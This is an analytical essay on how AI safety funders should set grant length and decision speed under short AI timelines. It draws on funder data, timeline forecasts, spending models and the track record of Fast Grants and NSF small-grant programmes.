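# Grant duration and speed of funding decisions under short AI timelines

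## What do grant length and decision speed have to do with AI timelines?

A funder making research grants has to choose how long to take over each decision and how long to commit to paying for the work. Both choices have become open questions in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people who work in the field, and some who fund it, think that AI able to do most of the work people do may be only a few years away. If they are right, a researcher who waits half a year for an answer loses a noticeable part of the time left, and a project that finishes in 2031 may finish too late. But a funder who responds by making every grant short risks getting only work that can be done in a few months.

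### From application to renewal

Most grants pass through the same stages. The applicant first describes the work, the people and the budget. BlueDot, which also trains people in AI safety, offers *Rapid Grants* of up to $20,000 through a form that takes about 15 minutes. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, usually seeks out its own grantees and starts with a conversation instead. Staff or outside experts then judge whether the work is worth doing, whether these people can do it and what it should cost. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the prospective grantee's time, after which senior staff often decide within a week or two. Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations.

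After a grant is approved, the funder and grantee still have to settle an agreement, and somebody has to check that the payment is lawful. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment at Coefficient Giving was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. BlueDot pays one lump sum and asks only for a short note within 60 days of the end of the grant. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, pays Challenge Fund grantees monthly in arrears, against reports on milestones, according to its *Grants* page, so the university or nonprofit normally has to cover the costs first. When the money is about to run out, the grantee may apply for a further grant, called a *renewal*, and go through most of the process again.

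*Decision time* is the time from a complete application to a yes or no. *Grant duration* is how long the funder has committed to pay for the work. Researchers feel *runway* most directly, which is how long a person or organisation can continue on money already secured. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives a small example. In October 2023 Joel Becker, who had a budget from the funding platform Manifund to grant at his own discretion, gave $7,200 to Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness. The grant gave Long five weeks of runway, which he spent on research instead of job applications. A year later he founded a research organisation, Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund chose this case to attract donors, so it shows what can follow from five weeks of runway but is not evidence of how often that happens.

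When a funder accepts applications only on fixed dates, applicants wait longer than the decision time because they must first wait for the next deadline. *Standard Due Dates*, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), shows the conventional schedule in American medical research. NIH takes applications for conference grants three times a year, so a scientist who has an idea on 13 April cannot submit it until 12 August. More generally, applications due between late January and early May go to scientific review in June or July and to an advisory council in August or October, and the work can start in September or December at the earliest.

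Decision time and grant duration also interact at renewal. If a funder takes three months to decide, a researcher on a two-year grant who wants no gap in pay must apply by the end of month 21, with 21 months of results to show. On a one-year grant, the researcher would have nine months of results, and on a six-month grant, three. The shorter the grant, the larger the share of it that passes before there is any evidence for judging the next one. Funders can reduce this problem. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, its farm animal team has a standard grant duration of two years, aims to start the renewal review at least three months before the grant ends, and often gives a final year of funding to grantees it stops supporting.

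Still, funders can choose grant length and decision speed separately. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI security work among other things, aims to decide on *Secure AI Grant* applications within eight weeks of each deadline, for both short and multi-year projects. A slow decision can also precede a fairly short grant. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others closed a joint call for research on the safety of interacting AI systems in August 2026. The grants last one to two years, and by 1 November the funders had announced no winners. In practice, however, long commitments tend to take longer to approve. Coefficient Giving's process allows four to six months for complex and multi-year grants, presumably because a mistake costs more. Funders can weaken this link by paying in stages, with later payments dependent on progress.

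### What AI safety research is, and who pays for it

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the technical side of the field into two problems, how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to and how to build systems that do not try. Work on the first includes monitoring AI agents and limiting what they can reach. The second is called alignment, which means getting advanced systems to act reliably as people intend. Related work includes interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model; evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities; and governance research, which covers the laws, standards and agreements under which companies build AI. Some of this work needs only a laptop and a few weeks, while other parts need large computing budgets, a team, or years of mathematics.

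Philanthropists fund much of the work done outside the AI companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gives the best overview of how much they give, though many of its figures are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz; formerly Open Philanthropy |
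| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Adviser to major donors, with funds of its own |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Pooled fund for work in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
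| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Shared grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11m | Training organisation with fast grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers |
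| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Public platform for proposals and donors |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million and $1.85 billion, with some double counting where one funder passes money through another. Several of the 2026 entries are uncertain. Longview's is a target from hiring material that it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the programme that includes model safety. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) draws the boundaries differently, and reports $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion on course for 2026 for technical safety, security and building up the field. By either count, Coefficient Giving supplies over half the total. There are also fewer independent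 sources of money than the table suggests, since Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving, provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and contributes to Lightcone Commons. A change in how fast Coefficient Giving decides or how long it commits would therefore affect much of the field.

Governments and companies also provide funding, often together. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had £27 million for its first 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA run AI Forge, a programme for universities. According to Manifund, AI Forge's current awards are about $1.5 million for one year. Companies also give computing power. In October 2026,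 the chip maker Nvidia committed an amount it values at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

### How AI timelines have shortened

*AI timelines* are estimates of when AI will be able to do most of the work people do, or will transform the economy. People with *short timelines* think this will probably happen within a few years. Forecasters extrapolate from things they can measure, then adjust for what the measurements leave out.

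The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members lean towards early dates, centres its forecasts on the "automated coder", a milestone that comes before full transformation. It is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. They did so largely because they now think AI's time horizon is growing faster than they had thought. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Both had estimated that it was doubling every five and a half months, and they now estimate four months and four and a half months respectively.

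In August the AI Futures Project added a simpler method for estimating when an automated coder will arrive. It starts from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that this factor is currently 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of roughly May 2028. With a doubling time of eight months, the date would be the middle of 2029.

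So much sensitivity to one uncertain number is a reason for funders to look beyond the median, which is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It may happen much later. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, put the chance of an automated coder at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, after lowering the model's figures to allow for unknown obstacles. On his numbers, a three-year grant starting in January 2027 has a 40 percent chance of ending before the milestone arrives. For a five-year grant starting on the same date, the chance is between 20 and 40 percent. Even these forecasts come from people at the early end of the debate, and they assume that progress runs as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

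Coefficient Giving has tried to plan for a range of AI timelines. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in September that their own timelines had shortened, but that most of the work was worth doing even if AI takes longer. One team plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others, organised by subject, hedge across different dates.

### Two pressures and a counterweight

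An applicant loses working time while waiting for a funding decision, and that loss matters more when timelines are short. Three months, for example, is a twelfth of a three-year window. But a hurried reviewer may fund bad projects or miss good ones. Coefficient Giving gave shorter timelines as one reason for cutting steps from its approvals. Its example was a first grant of $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

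It is less clear how short timelines should affect grant duration. Work that finishes in four or five years may concern AI systems that nobody uses any longer. By then, governments and companies may have made the decisions it was meant to inform, or AI may do the same research in a fraction of the time. These possibilities lower the expected value of late results, but they are a weaker argument against long grants. A five-year grant can produce something useful in its first year, and a researcher whose pay is secure may produce it sooner than one who is already writing the next application. A funder with short timelines might even reason that a three-year grant covers most of the period that matters, and that renewals would only interrupt the work.

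Some work cannot be divided into short projects. A person on a six-month grant who must show results after three months will sensibly choose a question that yields results in that time. A senior researcher may not leave a permanent post for a promise of half a year's salary. New organisations have to find a director, hire staff and secure computing power before they produce much, and Coefficient Giving argues that more money later cannot make up for time lost at this stage. These are reasons to start early and commit for longer, and short timelines make the early start more urgent. Coefficient Giving's post about its faster decisions also described a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and a three-year renewal of $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of the technology.

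## What does delay cost, and when does a long grant pay?

A simple calculation illustrates roughly how much is at stake in each choice. It assumes that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it arrives, and that safety research has its full value if it finishes before then and none otherwise. If the median time to arrival is *M* years, work that takes *t* years finishes in time with probability 2^(−*t*/*M*), which halves with every *M* years the work takes.

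| Median time to arrival | One-year project in time | Four-year project in time | Share of that chance lost to a three-month delay | Break-even value of a four-year project, relative to a one-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 79% | 40% | 5.6% | 2 times |
| 5 years | 87% | 57% | 3.4% | 1.5 times |
| 10 years | 93% | 76% | 1.7% | 1.2 times |
| 15 years | 95% | 83% | 1.1% | 1.15 times |

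With a median timeline of three years, waiting three months for a decision lowers a one-year project's chance of being in time from 79 percent to 75 percent. A careful review can justify that delay. Suppose that one in ten of the projects a funder approves in haste is worthless, and that three more months of review would replace it with a good one. The review would raise the value of the funder's grants by 11 percent, about twice the loss from the delay. If the review takes six months, the loss is 10.9 percent, which cancels the gain. With a median of 15 years, even a six-month delay reduces the grants' value by only 2.3 percent.

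These calculations assume that reviewers learn something in the extra time. Months spent waiting in a queue delay the project just as much without improving the decision. The model also assumes that a delay changes only the project's start date. If the applicant gives up and takes another job, the funder loses the project's entire value.

The last column of the table compares one long project with one short one, without adjusting for cost. Four years of a researcher's pay would also cover four one-year projects in a row. To match those four projects, the four-year project would have to be worth 4 times as much as a single short one even if AI were never coming. With a median of 15 years the figure is 4.3, and with a median of three years it is 5.8. The three-year median therefore raises the threshold by almost half, but most of the threshold is due to the project taking four years.

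The model also undervalues long projects because it leaves out the results that many of them produce along the way. With a three-year median, a four-year project that delivers a quarter of its value at the end of each year keeps 58 percent of that value on average, compared with 40 percent if it delivers everything at the end. The model also omits the value that some research keeps after AI arrives. If late work keeps 30 percent of its value, the break-even figure for a four-year project falls from 2 to about 1.5. In both cases, the project's value depends on how soon the work becomes useful, whatever the length of the grant.

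### The freedom to redirect money

The best argument for short commitments is that a funder may learn something that changes its mind. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that, after the first year of a four-year project, the funder would rather spend the money elsewhere. Paying year by year then saves 0.3 years of funding on average. If each of the three renewals takes the researcher more than about five weeks of work, the saving disappears. If the chance of wanting to stop is 40 percent, the saving is 1.2 years, which is more time than any reasonable renewal process would take. So the argument depends on how often funders would stop, and on whether they have something better to pay for.

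There are reasons to expect people to change their minds about which work is useful. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see which work will help against it, a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years on a part of the problem that turns out not to matter, or that other people would have solved anyway. Ord thought that specific research done early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. At the time, though, surveys of experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. The discount on early research should be much smaller for someone with short timelines, who can experiment on systems that probably resemble the ones that will matter.

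*Which questions can't we punt?* argues that AI strategy researchers should try harder to pick questions that need an answer soon. It lists the alignment of superintelligent AI and the welfare of AI systems among the areas where more can be left until later. This argument is about what to fund rather than how long to fund it, because a one-year grant is no better than a three-year grant if the question could wait five years.

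The prospect of AI arriving mid-grant is also a weaker reason for short commitments than it may seem. If AI arrives two years into a four-year grant, the last two years of money buy nothing in the model, but money kept in the bank would not have bought any timely research either. Holding it back helps only if the funder has a good use for it after AI arrives, or finds a better project before then. A funder can also let the grantee change course by supporting a person or an organisation instead of a fixed plan. Ord made a similar point about general resources such as money, skilled people and political influence, which keep their value when priorities shift because they can be used for something else.

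### Steps that must follow one another

Adding people does not speed up all research. If four people can divide a project of four person-years between them, they finish in a year, and with a three-year median they have a 79 percent chance of being in time. If the project instead has four year-long steps, each depending on the result of the last, it takes four years however many people the funder hires, and the chance is 40 percent. Starting a year earlier would raise that to 50 percent, while a three-month funding gap after each of the first three steps would lower it to 33 percent. A one-year grant with no prospect of renewal pays for only the first step, which may be of little use alone.

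Ord calls this property serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. He was least sure about this factor. The business examples he knew suggested that such sequences took a couple of years at most, and he could not say how far ahead of the danger they had to begin. Twelve years later, researchers have still done little to measure serial depth.

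In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell has since made the idea more precise. He writes that the useful amount of research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or ways to divide up their work and recombine it. No number of engineers can double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, usually over several rounds. The same limit applies to AI researchers. Training an AI model involves computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any single one.

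*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* makes the popular proposal that, because timelines are short, funders should aim to allocate between $1 billion and $50 billion a year over the next two to three years, most obviously by paying for AI labour. If Trammell is right, such grants would fund many parallel experiments but produce relatively little progress on problems that have to be solved in order. He adds that faster chips would shorten the experiments, that more intelligent models might need fewer of them, and that hardly anyone has studied how tight the limit is. If AI does shorten the later steps of a research programme, a funder has less reason to pay now for years three and four and more reason to pay for years one and two, since the AI will need the results of those first two years to work from.

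Hiring also adds delay. An organisation that spends a year recruiting before it produces anything loses 21 percent of its expected output if the median AI timeline is three years, and 5 percent if it is 15 years. It can bear that loss if it then works for several years, but a one-year grant would run out just as the organisation became productive.

### Planning for the whole spread of dates

No funder knows the median, *M*. A funder might think *M* is equally likely to be three years or 15, which implies a 50 percent chance that AI arrives within about six years. If the funder treated six years as a deadline, it would accept a project that finishes in five years and reject one that finishes in seven, even though their chances of finishing before AI arrives are similar, at 55 and 46 percent.

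Putting the single figure of six years into the formula is also a mistake. For a line of research that needs 20 years, it gives about a 10 percent chance of finishing in time, while the two views together give 20 percent, almost all of it from the case where AI is slow. The single figure also makes projects of a year or so look slightly safer than they are. With both views included, a four-year project has to be worth 1.4 times a one-year project. The funder will also learn as it waits, because four years without transformative AI would raise the odds in favour of the longer median from even to about two to one.

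Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that people should plan this way because the experts disagree and most of them are individually unsure. Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a later milestone than the automated coder, was 2030. His 80 percent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A constant yearly chance with a four-year median would leave 10 percent for dates more than 13 years away, but Kokotajlo left 10 percent for dates more than 25 years away. The simple model therefore undervalues very long projects even for someone with short timelines. Kokotajlo gave a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current American presidential term and 35 percent during the next,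 so a project ending in January 2033 would have had a 37 percent chance of finishing before such AI arrived.

Ord's own median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. He gives the example of a book that takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80 percent of its value. On Kokotajlo's dates it would lose somewhat more than half. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he kept 2038 as his median but could not rule out arrival within nine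 months.

A funder with hundreds of grants can support some projects that produce results early and others that produce them late, which an individual researcher cannot easily do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind handles uncertain timelines in a related way, seeking an "anytime" approach that developers could put in place if very capable AI arrived before the end of the decade. A long grant can also be useful if such AI arrives early, provided the grantee produces usable results at intervals. Funders could reasonably ask for such results before asking for a shorter project.

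### Should funders act as if timelines were shorter than they think?

Some people go further and argue for giving short timelines more weight than their probability alone would give them. Cotton-Barratt (2015) made an early formal case for this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Other things being equal, he prefers earlier work and work on risks that might come early, because extra work helps less as the total grows and because more people will join in later. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to help than if it comes late, and there will be no second chance. He concludes that the field may be investing too little in the early scenarios, even though they are relatively unlikely.

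If work matters three times as much when the median timeline is three years as when it is 15, the funder in the illustration should weight the two cases three to one instead of equally. The break-even value of a four-year project then rises from 1.4 to 1.65 times that of a one-year project. This would change some decisions, but a very good long project would still be worth funding.

The factor of three is also open to dispute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that safety work is more neglected and the risk of AI taking control is higher if AI comes soon. But it argues that longer timelines allow funding and the number of researchers to grow, and give people time to learn what to do. The value of preventing a takeover also depends on what follows. The two authors estimate that a future in which humanity keeps control is worth 30 to 50 percent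 more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, largely because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Work in the early scenario would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by 30 to 50 percent more to do as much good.

According to the note, experienced researchers who can start immediately probably clear that bar. Funders probably do not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and the authors advise them to concentrate on dates closer to 2035. These numbers are rough. The authors' estimates of how good the future will be differ about fivefold, and they write that on another day they might have ranked the early scenario highest.

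Advice that differs for funders and researchers is hard to apply, because funders pay researchers. A sensible reading is that grants to people already doing useful work should target early arrival of AI, and so need quick decisions, while grants to new organisations and new researchers should target later arrival and can run for longer. Ord adds that people already working on the risks of AI hedge heavily against early arrival, and may now be betting on it rather than hedging. However, a project designed for short timelines often helps even if AI comes late, if only because it trains people who can move on to the next problem, while a ten-year plan is seldom much use if AI arrives in year two.

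### Models of when to spend

The most detailed model of how fast AI safety funders should spend their money is in Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In the model, a single funder divides its capital each year between research, influence over AI developers, and saving. Research and influence add up to preparedness. As preparedness grows, the chance of a good outcome rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer program searches for the spending plan that gives the best chance of a good outcome across all the dates on which AGI might arrive.

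With a median arrival in 2030 and a hard safety problem, the best plan was to spend about 35 percent of capital a year during the 2020s. With a median of 2050 and an equally hard problem, it was to spend about 5 percent, because the funder did better by saving until it could afford to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer estimated actual spending at no more than 3 percent. In the earlier, simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate never exceeded 5 percent a year, even with an aggressive timeline.

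The direction of these results is more believable than the numbers. Cook and Corlouer's program has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports having thought about some of his guesses for only five minutes. They based the starting capital partly on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. When they varied nearly all the inputs, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best was about 8 percent until then and 6 percent afterwards. These rates were still higher than what funders were spending, but far below 35 percent.

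A funder can spend a fifth of its capital each year on either one-year projects or instalments of five-year ones, so a high spending rate does not require short grants. Two of the model's assumptions favour sustained support for research. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling a year's research spending adds only 23 percent to that year's progress. At that rate, spending four years' budget in one year would produce about a year and a half's worth of research. They also assume that research loses only about 3 percent of its value a year, while influence over AI developers halves in less than three years as companies rise and fall. On those figures, a funder can pay for research well before it is needed but has to keep renewing its influence.

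*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forecast from July 2026, projects that the supply of money will jump in 2028, when the OpenAI Foundation and the founders of Anthropic may be able to turn more of their shares into cash. If it does, current funders have less reason to save, and a two-year grant made now would last until other donors could take over. But the forecast depends almost entirely on these two sources, and if one fell through, the other probably would too. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. This supports larger budgets but doesn't settle the terms of individual grants.

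Cook and Corlouer also tested what happens if funders get a "fire alarm", meaning they know six months ahead that AGI is about to arrive. Letting funders spend 10 percent of their money in those six months improved the model's measure of success by 36 percent. Cook and Corlouer expected extra spending on research to achieve very little so late, and extra spending on influence to achieve somewhat more. They set the share as low as 10 percent partly because funders might not be able to complete the transactions in time.

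## Where did fast grants come from, and did they work?

Funders faced a real emergency of this kind in the spring of 2020. The economist Tyler Cowen, the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu contacted leading virologists and found that many were waiting for permission to use their existing grants on COVID-19. About ten days after having the idea, the three launched Fast Grants. They described the programme a year later in *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, published by the venture capital firm a16z. Other funders soon copied the model, including some that support AI safety research.

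### Thirty minutes to apply, 48 hours to decide

The application form took less than half an hour to complete. The founders promised a decision within 48 hours and the money a few days later. According to Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, applicants had to lead a research group at an academic institution and already be working on something that could help with the pandemic within six months. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000.

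The founders expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 in the first week. Cowen reported in Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants update* (2020) that, a little over two weeks after conceiving the project, they had made over 100 grants worth more than $18 million. In 2020 they raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging perhaps $190,000 each.

Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on a pool of over 6,000 applications. That comes to between four and eight minutes of reviewing per application in total. At least three people read every application that won a grant, but enthusiasm from one or two of them was enough for approval. The founders doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many of their decisions. They could have tested this by having a second group review a sample with more time, but they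 report no such test.

Only about one application in 23 succeeded, but each form took half an hour, so applications took scientists less than 12 hours in total for each grant made. *Early stage funding markets for science* (Asparouhova, 2023) reports one scientist's estimate that conventional grant writing takes at least a month of full-time work. At that rate, 23 applications would take at least 23 months.

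The 48-hour promise applied to the first call, which produced more than 130 grants. When the founders reopened applications in July, they gave themselves 14 days to decide, because many of the obvious projects were already under way and the remaining proposals often deserved closer reading.

One of the grants went to SalivaDirect, a Yale project which showed that saliva tests could work as well as deep nasal swabs at a time when swabs and staff trained to use them were scarce. Others went to laboratories tracking new variants of the virus. The founders estimate that these grants helped to raise American surveillance sequencing about sixfold around the start of 2021. They also funded a number of American trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them, which limited the benefit of making funding decisions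 in two days.

### What the recipients reported

In 2021 the founders surveyed the people they had funded. *COVID 'Fast Grants' sped up pandemic science* (2021), a news story in *Nature*, reports 80 respondents, or 81 on one question, and more than 260 grants. Of the respondents, 32 percent said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64 percent (67 percent in *Nature*) said the work would not have happened without it.

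The survey also asked about science funding in general. Of the respondents, 57 percent said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78 percent said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. With that freedom, 81 percent said they would be more ambitious, 62 percent would work outside their usual field, and 44 percent would pursue more hypotheses that other people think unlikely.

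Everyone who answered had won a grant. The founders had turned down well over 5,000 applications, and could have asked the applicants who came closest to winning what happened to their projects. If most of them gave up, the 64 percent figure would be much more convincing, but if most found other money within a few months, Fast Grants mainly saved time. Recipients also had reason to answer favorably because the donor might fund them again, and those whose projects had gone well may have been more likely to reply.

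The founders concede that most recipients might have raised the money eventually. Their best guess is that they brought some quite important work forward by perhaps six months. That is at the low end of the estimate in The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*, a page for donors, which said the acceleration could be as much as six to nine months. The founders' estimate is plausible, and a gain of six months would be valuable in a pandemic, but it is a guess by the people who ran the programme. Shahar Avin, a philosopher at Cambridge, told *Nature* that it was still important to find out whether the projects produced results as good as those of slower funding.

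The 78 percent figure has little to do with decision time. The founders say the question was about existing funding with the constraints removed, while *Nature* says it was about "unconstrained, permanent funding". If *Nature*'s wording is right, scientists may have been responding to never having to apply again as much as to the freedom to choose their own projects. A funder therefore can't tell from the answer whether to lengthen its grants or loosen their terms. The figure also doesn't show that the different research scientists wish to do would be better.

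### An older public precedent

The US government had been making small grants without outside reviewers for 30 years. In 1987 the engineering directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF) began a trial of quick awards for novel ideas. From the 1990 financial year, every NSF programme officer could make Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER). In *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*, Seiken traces the change to complaints that peer reviewers were too conservative.

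Applicants usually discussed the idea with a programme officer and then sent a proposal of a few pages, which the officer alone approved or rejected. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) reports that NSF made 4,972 SGER awards over 16 years, for a total of $284 million, so the average grant was under $60,000. In 2005, NSF funded 76 percent of the SGER proposals it received, more than three times the rate for reviewed proposals, because the conversations had already filtered out many unsuitable ideas.

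By 2009 NSF had replaced SGER with EAGER grants, which pay for early work on untested ideas, and RAPID grants, which pay for urgent work, such as collecting data after a disaster before the data are lost. The National Science Foundation's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) gives the limits below for both, and its *Merit Review Process* (2023) gives the 2021 success rates.

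| | Size | Duration | Who judges it | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | $10,000 to $500,000 | Useful results wanted within six months | Three or more outside scientists | about 4% |
| SGER | Up to $200,000, later raised | Up to two years at first | Programme officer | 76% (2005) |
| RAPID | Up to $300,000 | Up to one year | Programme officer | 86% (2021) |
| EAGER | Up to $400,000 | Up to two years | Programme officer | 75% (2021) |
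| Ordinary NSF research grant | About $198,000 a year on average | Three years on average | Usually three to five outside reviewers, then programme officer | 26% (2021) |

NSF decided 65 percent of all its proposals within six months in 2021, down from 78 percent in 2012.

NSF's RAPID grants were a partial exception to what the founders of Fast Grants called a lethargic institutional response to the pandemic. NSF invited COVID-19 proposals outside medicine and made 869 RAPID awards in the 2020 financial year, up from 142 the year before. Asparouhova reports that RAPID spending rose from $11.5 million to $120.1 million, more than twice what Fast Grants raised, and that NSF could respond more quickly because it did not have to design a programme first. Fast Grants filled a gap in biomedical research, where scientists looked mainly to NIH for funding and, by the founders' account, NIH typically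 takes 200 to 600 days to decide.

### Did one grant in ten transform a field?

Advocates of small, fast grants often cite Wagner and Alexander's finding that more than 10 percent of SGER awards had transformative results. Wagner and Alexander's method was less rigorous than Good Science Project's *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF* suggests. In it, David Lang, who runs a foundation that makes such grants, writes that they defined these results rigorously.

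Wagner and Alexander's team interviewed 20 NSF programme managers, surveyed more than 4,000 grantees (80 percent replied), and collected citation and patent data. They then chose projects that the grantee or programme officer had described as transformative or likely to be. They preferred grants from before 2002, whose effects had had time to show, and used citations and other documents to check that the results were significant. In one of the five cases the article describes, a researcher used an SGER award to help show that tiny pores in a membrane could detect DNA and measure its length, which became the basis of a new sequencing method.

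Although that method is good for finding successes, it is a poor way to count them. Ten percent of the awards would be about 500 projects, and the article does not report how many the team assessed or how many passed. The team had decided beforehand to expect significant outcomes from about 10 percent of projects and spectacular ones from 1 percent. The conclusion, however, applies the figure of more than 10 percent to spectacular success, described as the creation of whole new fields, and Wagner and Alexander do not explain how they reached that figure.

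The SGER team also had no comparison group, since nobody applied its method to ordinary NSF grants. Its 3 percent benchmark comes from a National Academies report on what to expect of high-risk research. *The Promise and Perils of Transformative Research* adds that NSF put the words "potentially transformative" into the SGER guidelines only after 2004, so the team judged most of the grants against an aim NSF had not yet written down when it awarded them. Technopolis' *Evaluation of the ESRC Transformative Research Scheme* used a better test on a British programme. Its panel of senior academics compared the scheme's outputs with those of standard grants without knowing which were which.

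Even a reliable figure would be little help in judging speed, because Wagner and Alexander left urgent grants out of their assessment, which examined whether officers could pick good ideas without peer review. They also say urgent grants were under 5 percent of the total in every year. That is hard to reconcile with their count of 220 grants with "Katrina" in the title, since NSF made only about 310 SGER awards in an average year.

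The survey better supports a more modest claim, that a small grant can lead to a larger one. Two-thirds of the grantees who answered had based an ordinary proposal on their first SGER results, or planned to. Of those known to have applied, 73 percent had already won an award. In the same study, NSF staff and grantees reported that the grants were too short to both recruit students and postdocs and finish the work, so the programme trained few people.

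### Why NSF officers made so few of them

NSF allowed but did not require its officers to spend up to 5 percent of their funds on SGER awards, and a 2001 review found that they were spending about 0.6 percent. Arden Bement, then NSF's director, urged them to spend up to 5 percent on EAGER and RAPID. By Lang's figures, spending on the two together stayed below 3 percent even in 2020 and has declined since. NSF states on its *Funding Information* page that it has no specific budget target for transformative research.

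Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF did not reward officers for taking risks. Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, similarly told *Nature* that public funders in general tolerate less failure because they are spending taxpayers' money. Workload may matter as much. An officer with $5 million can make about eight ordinary three-year grants, for which outside reviewers do much of the reading, or nearly 90 grants of the average SGER size, each of which requires the officer to have a conversation and make the decision personally. *Micro-ARPAs* (Lang, 2024) proposes appointing programme managers who do nothing but make small, fast grants, which would at least deal with the workload.

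NSF has since moved its ordinary grants some way towards the same model. Since December 2025, a full proposal has needed only two reviewers, one of whom can be on NSF's staff. According to a memo reproduced in the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process*, NSF made the change because programme officers generally know enough to recommend a decision without the usual three or more reviews, and because it wants to issue its 2026 awards faster.

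### Applicants without a laboratory

Everyone eligible for Fast Grants already had a university post and a research project under way. Their universities had spent years judging them, which helps explain how reviewers could assess an application in a few minutes. The reviewers gave no formal credit for an applicant's institution, but a large share of the grants went to people at the top 20 universities.

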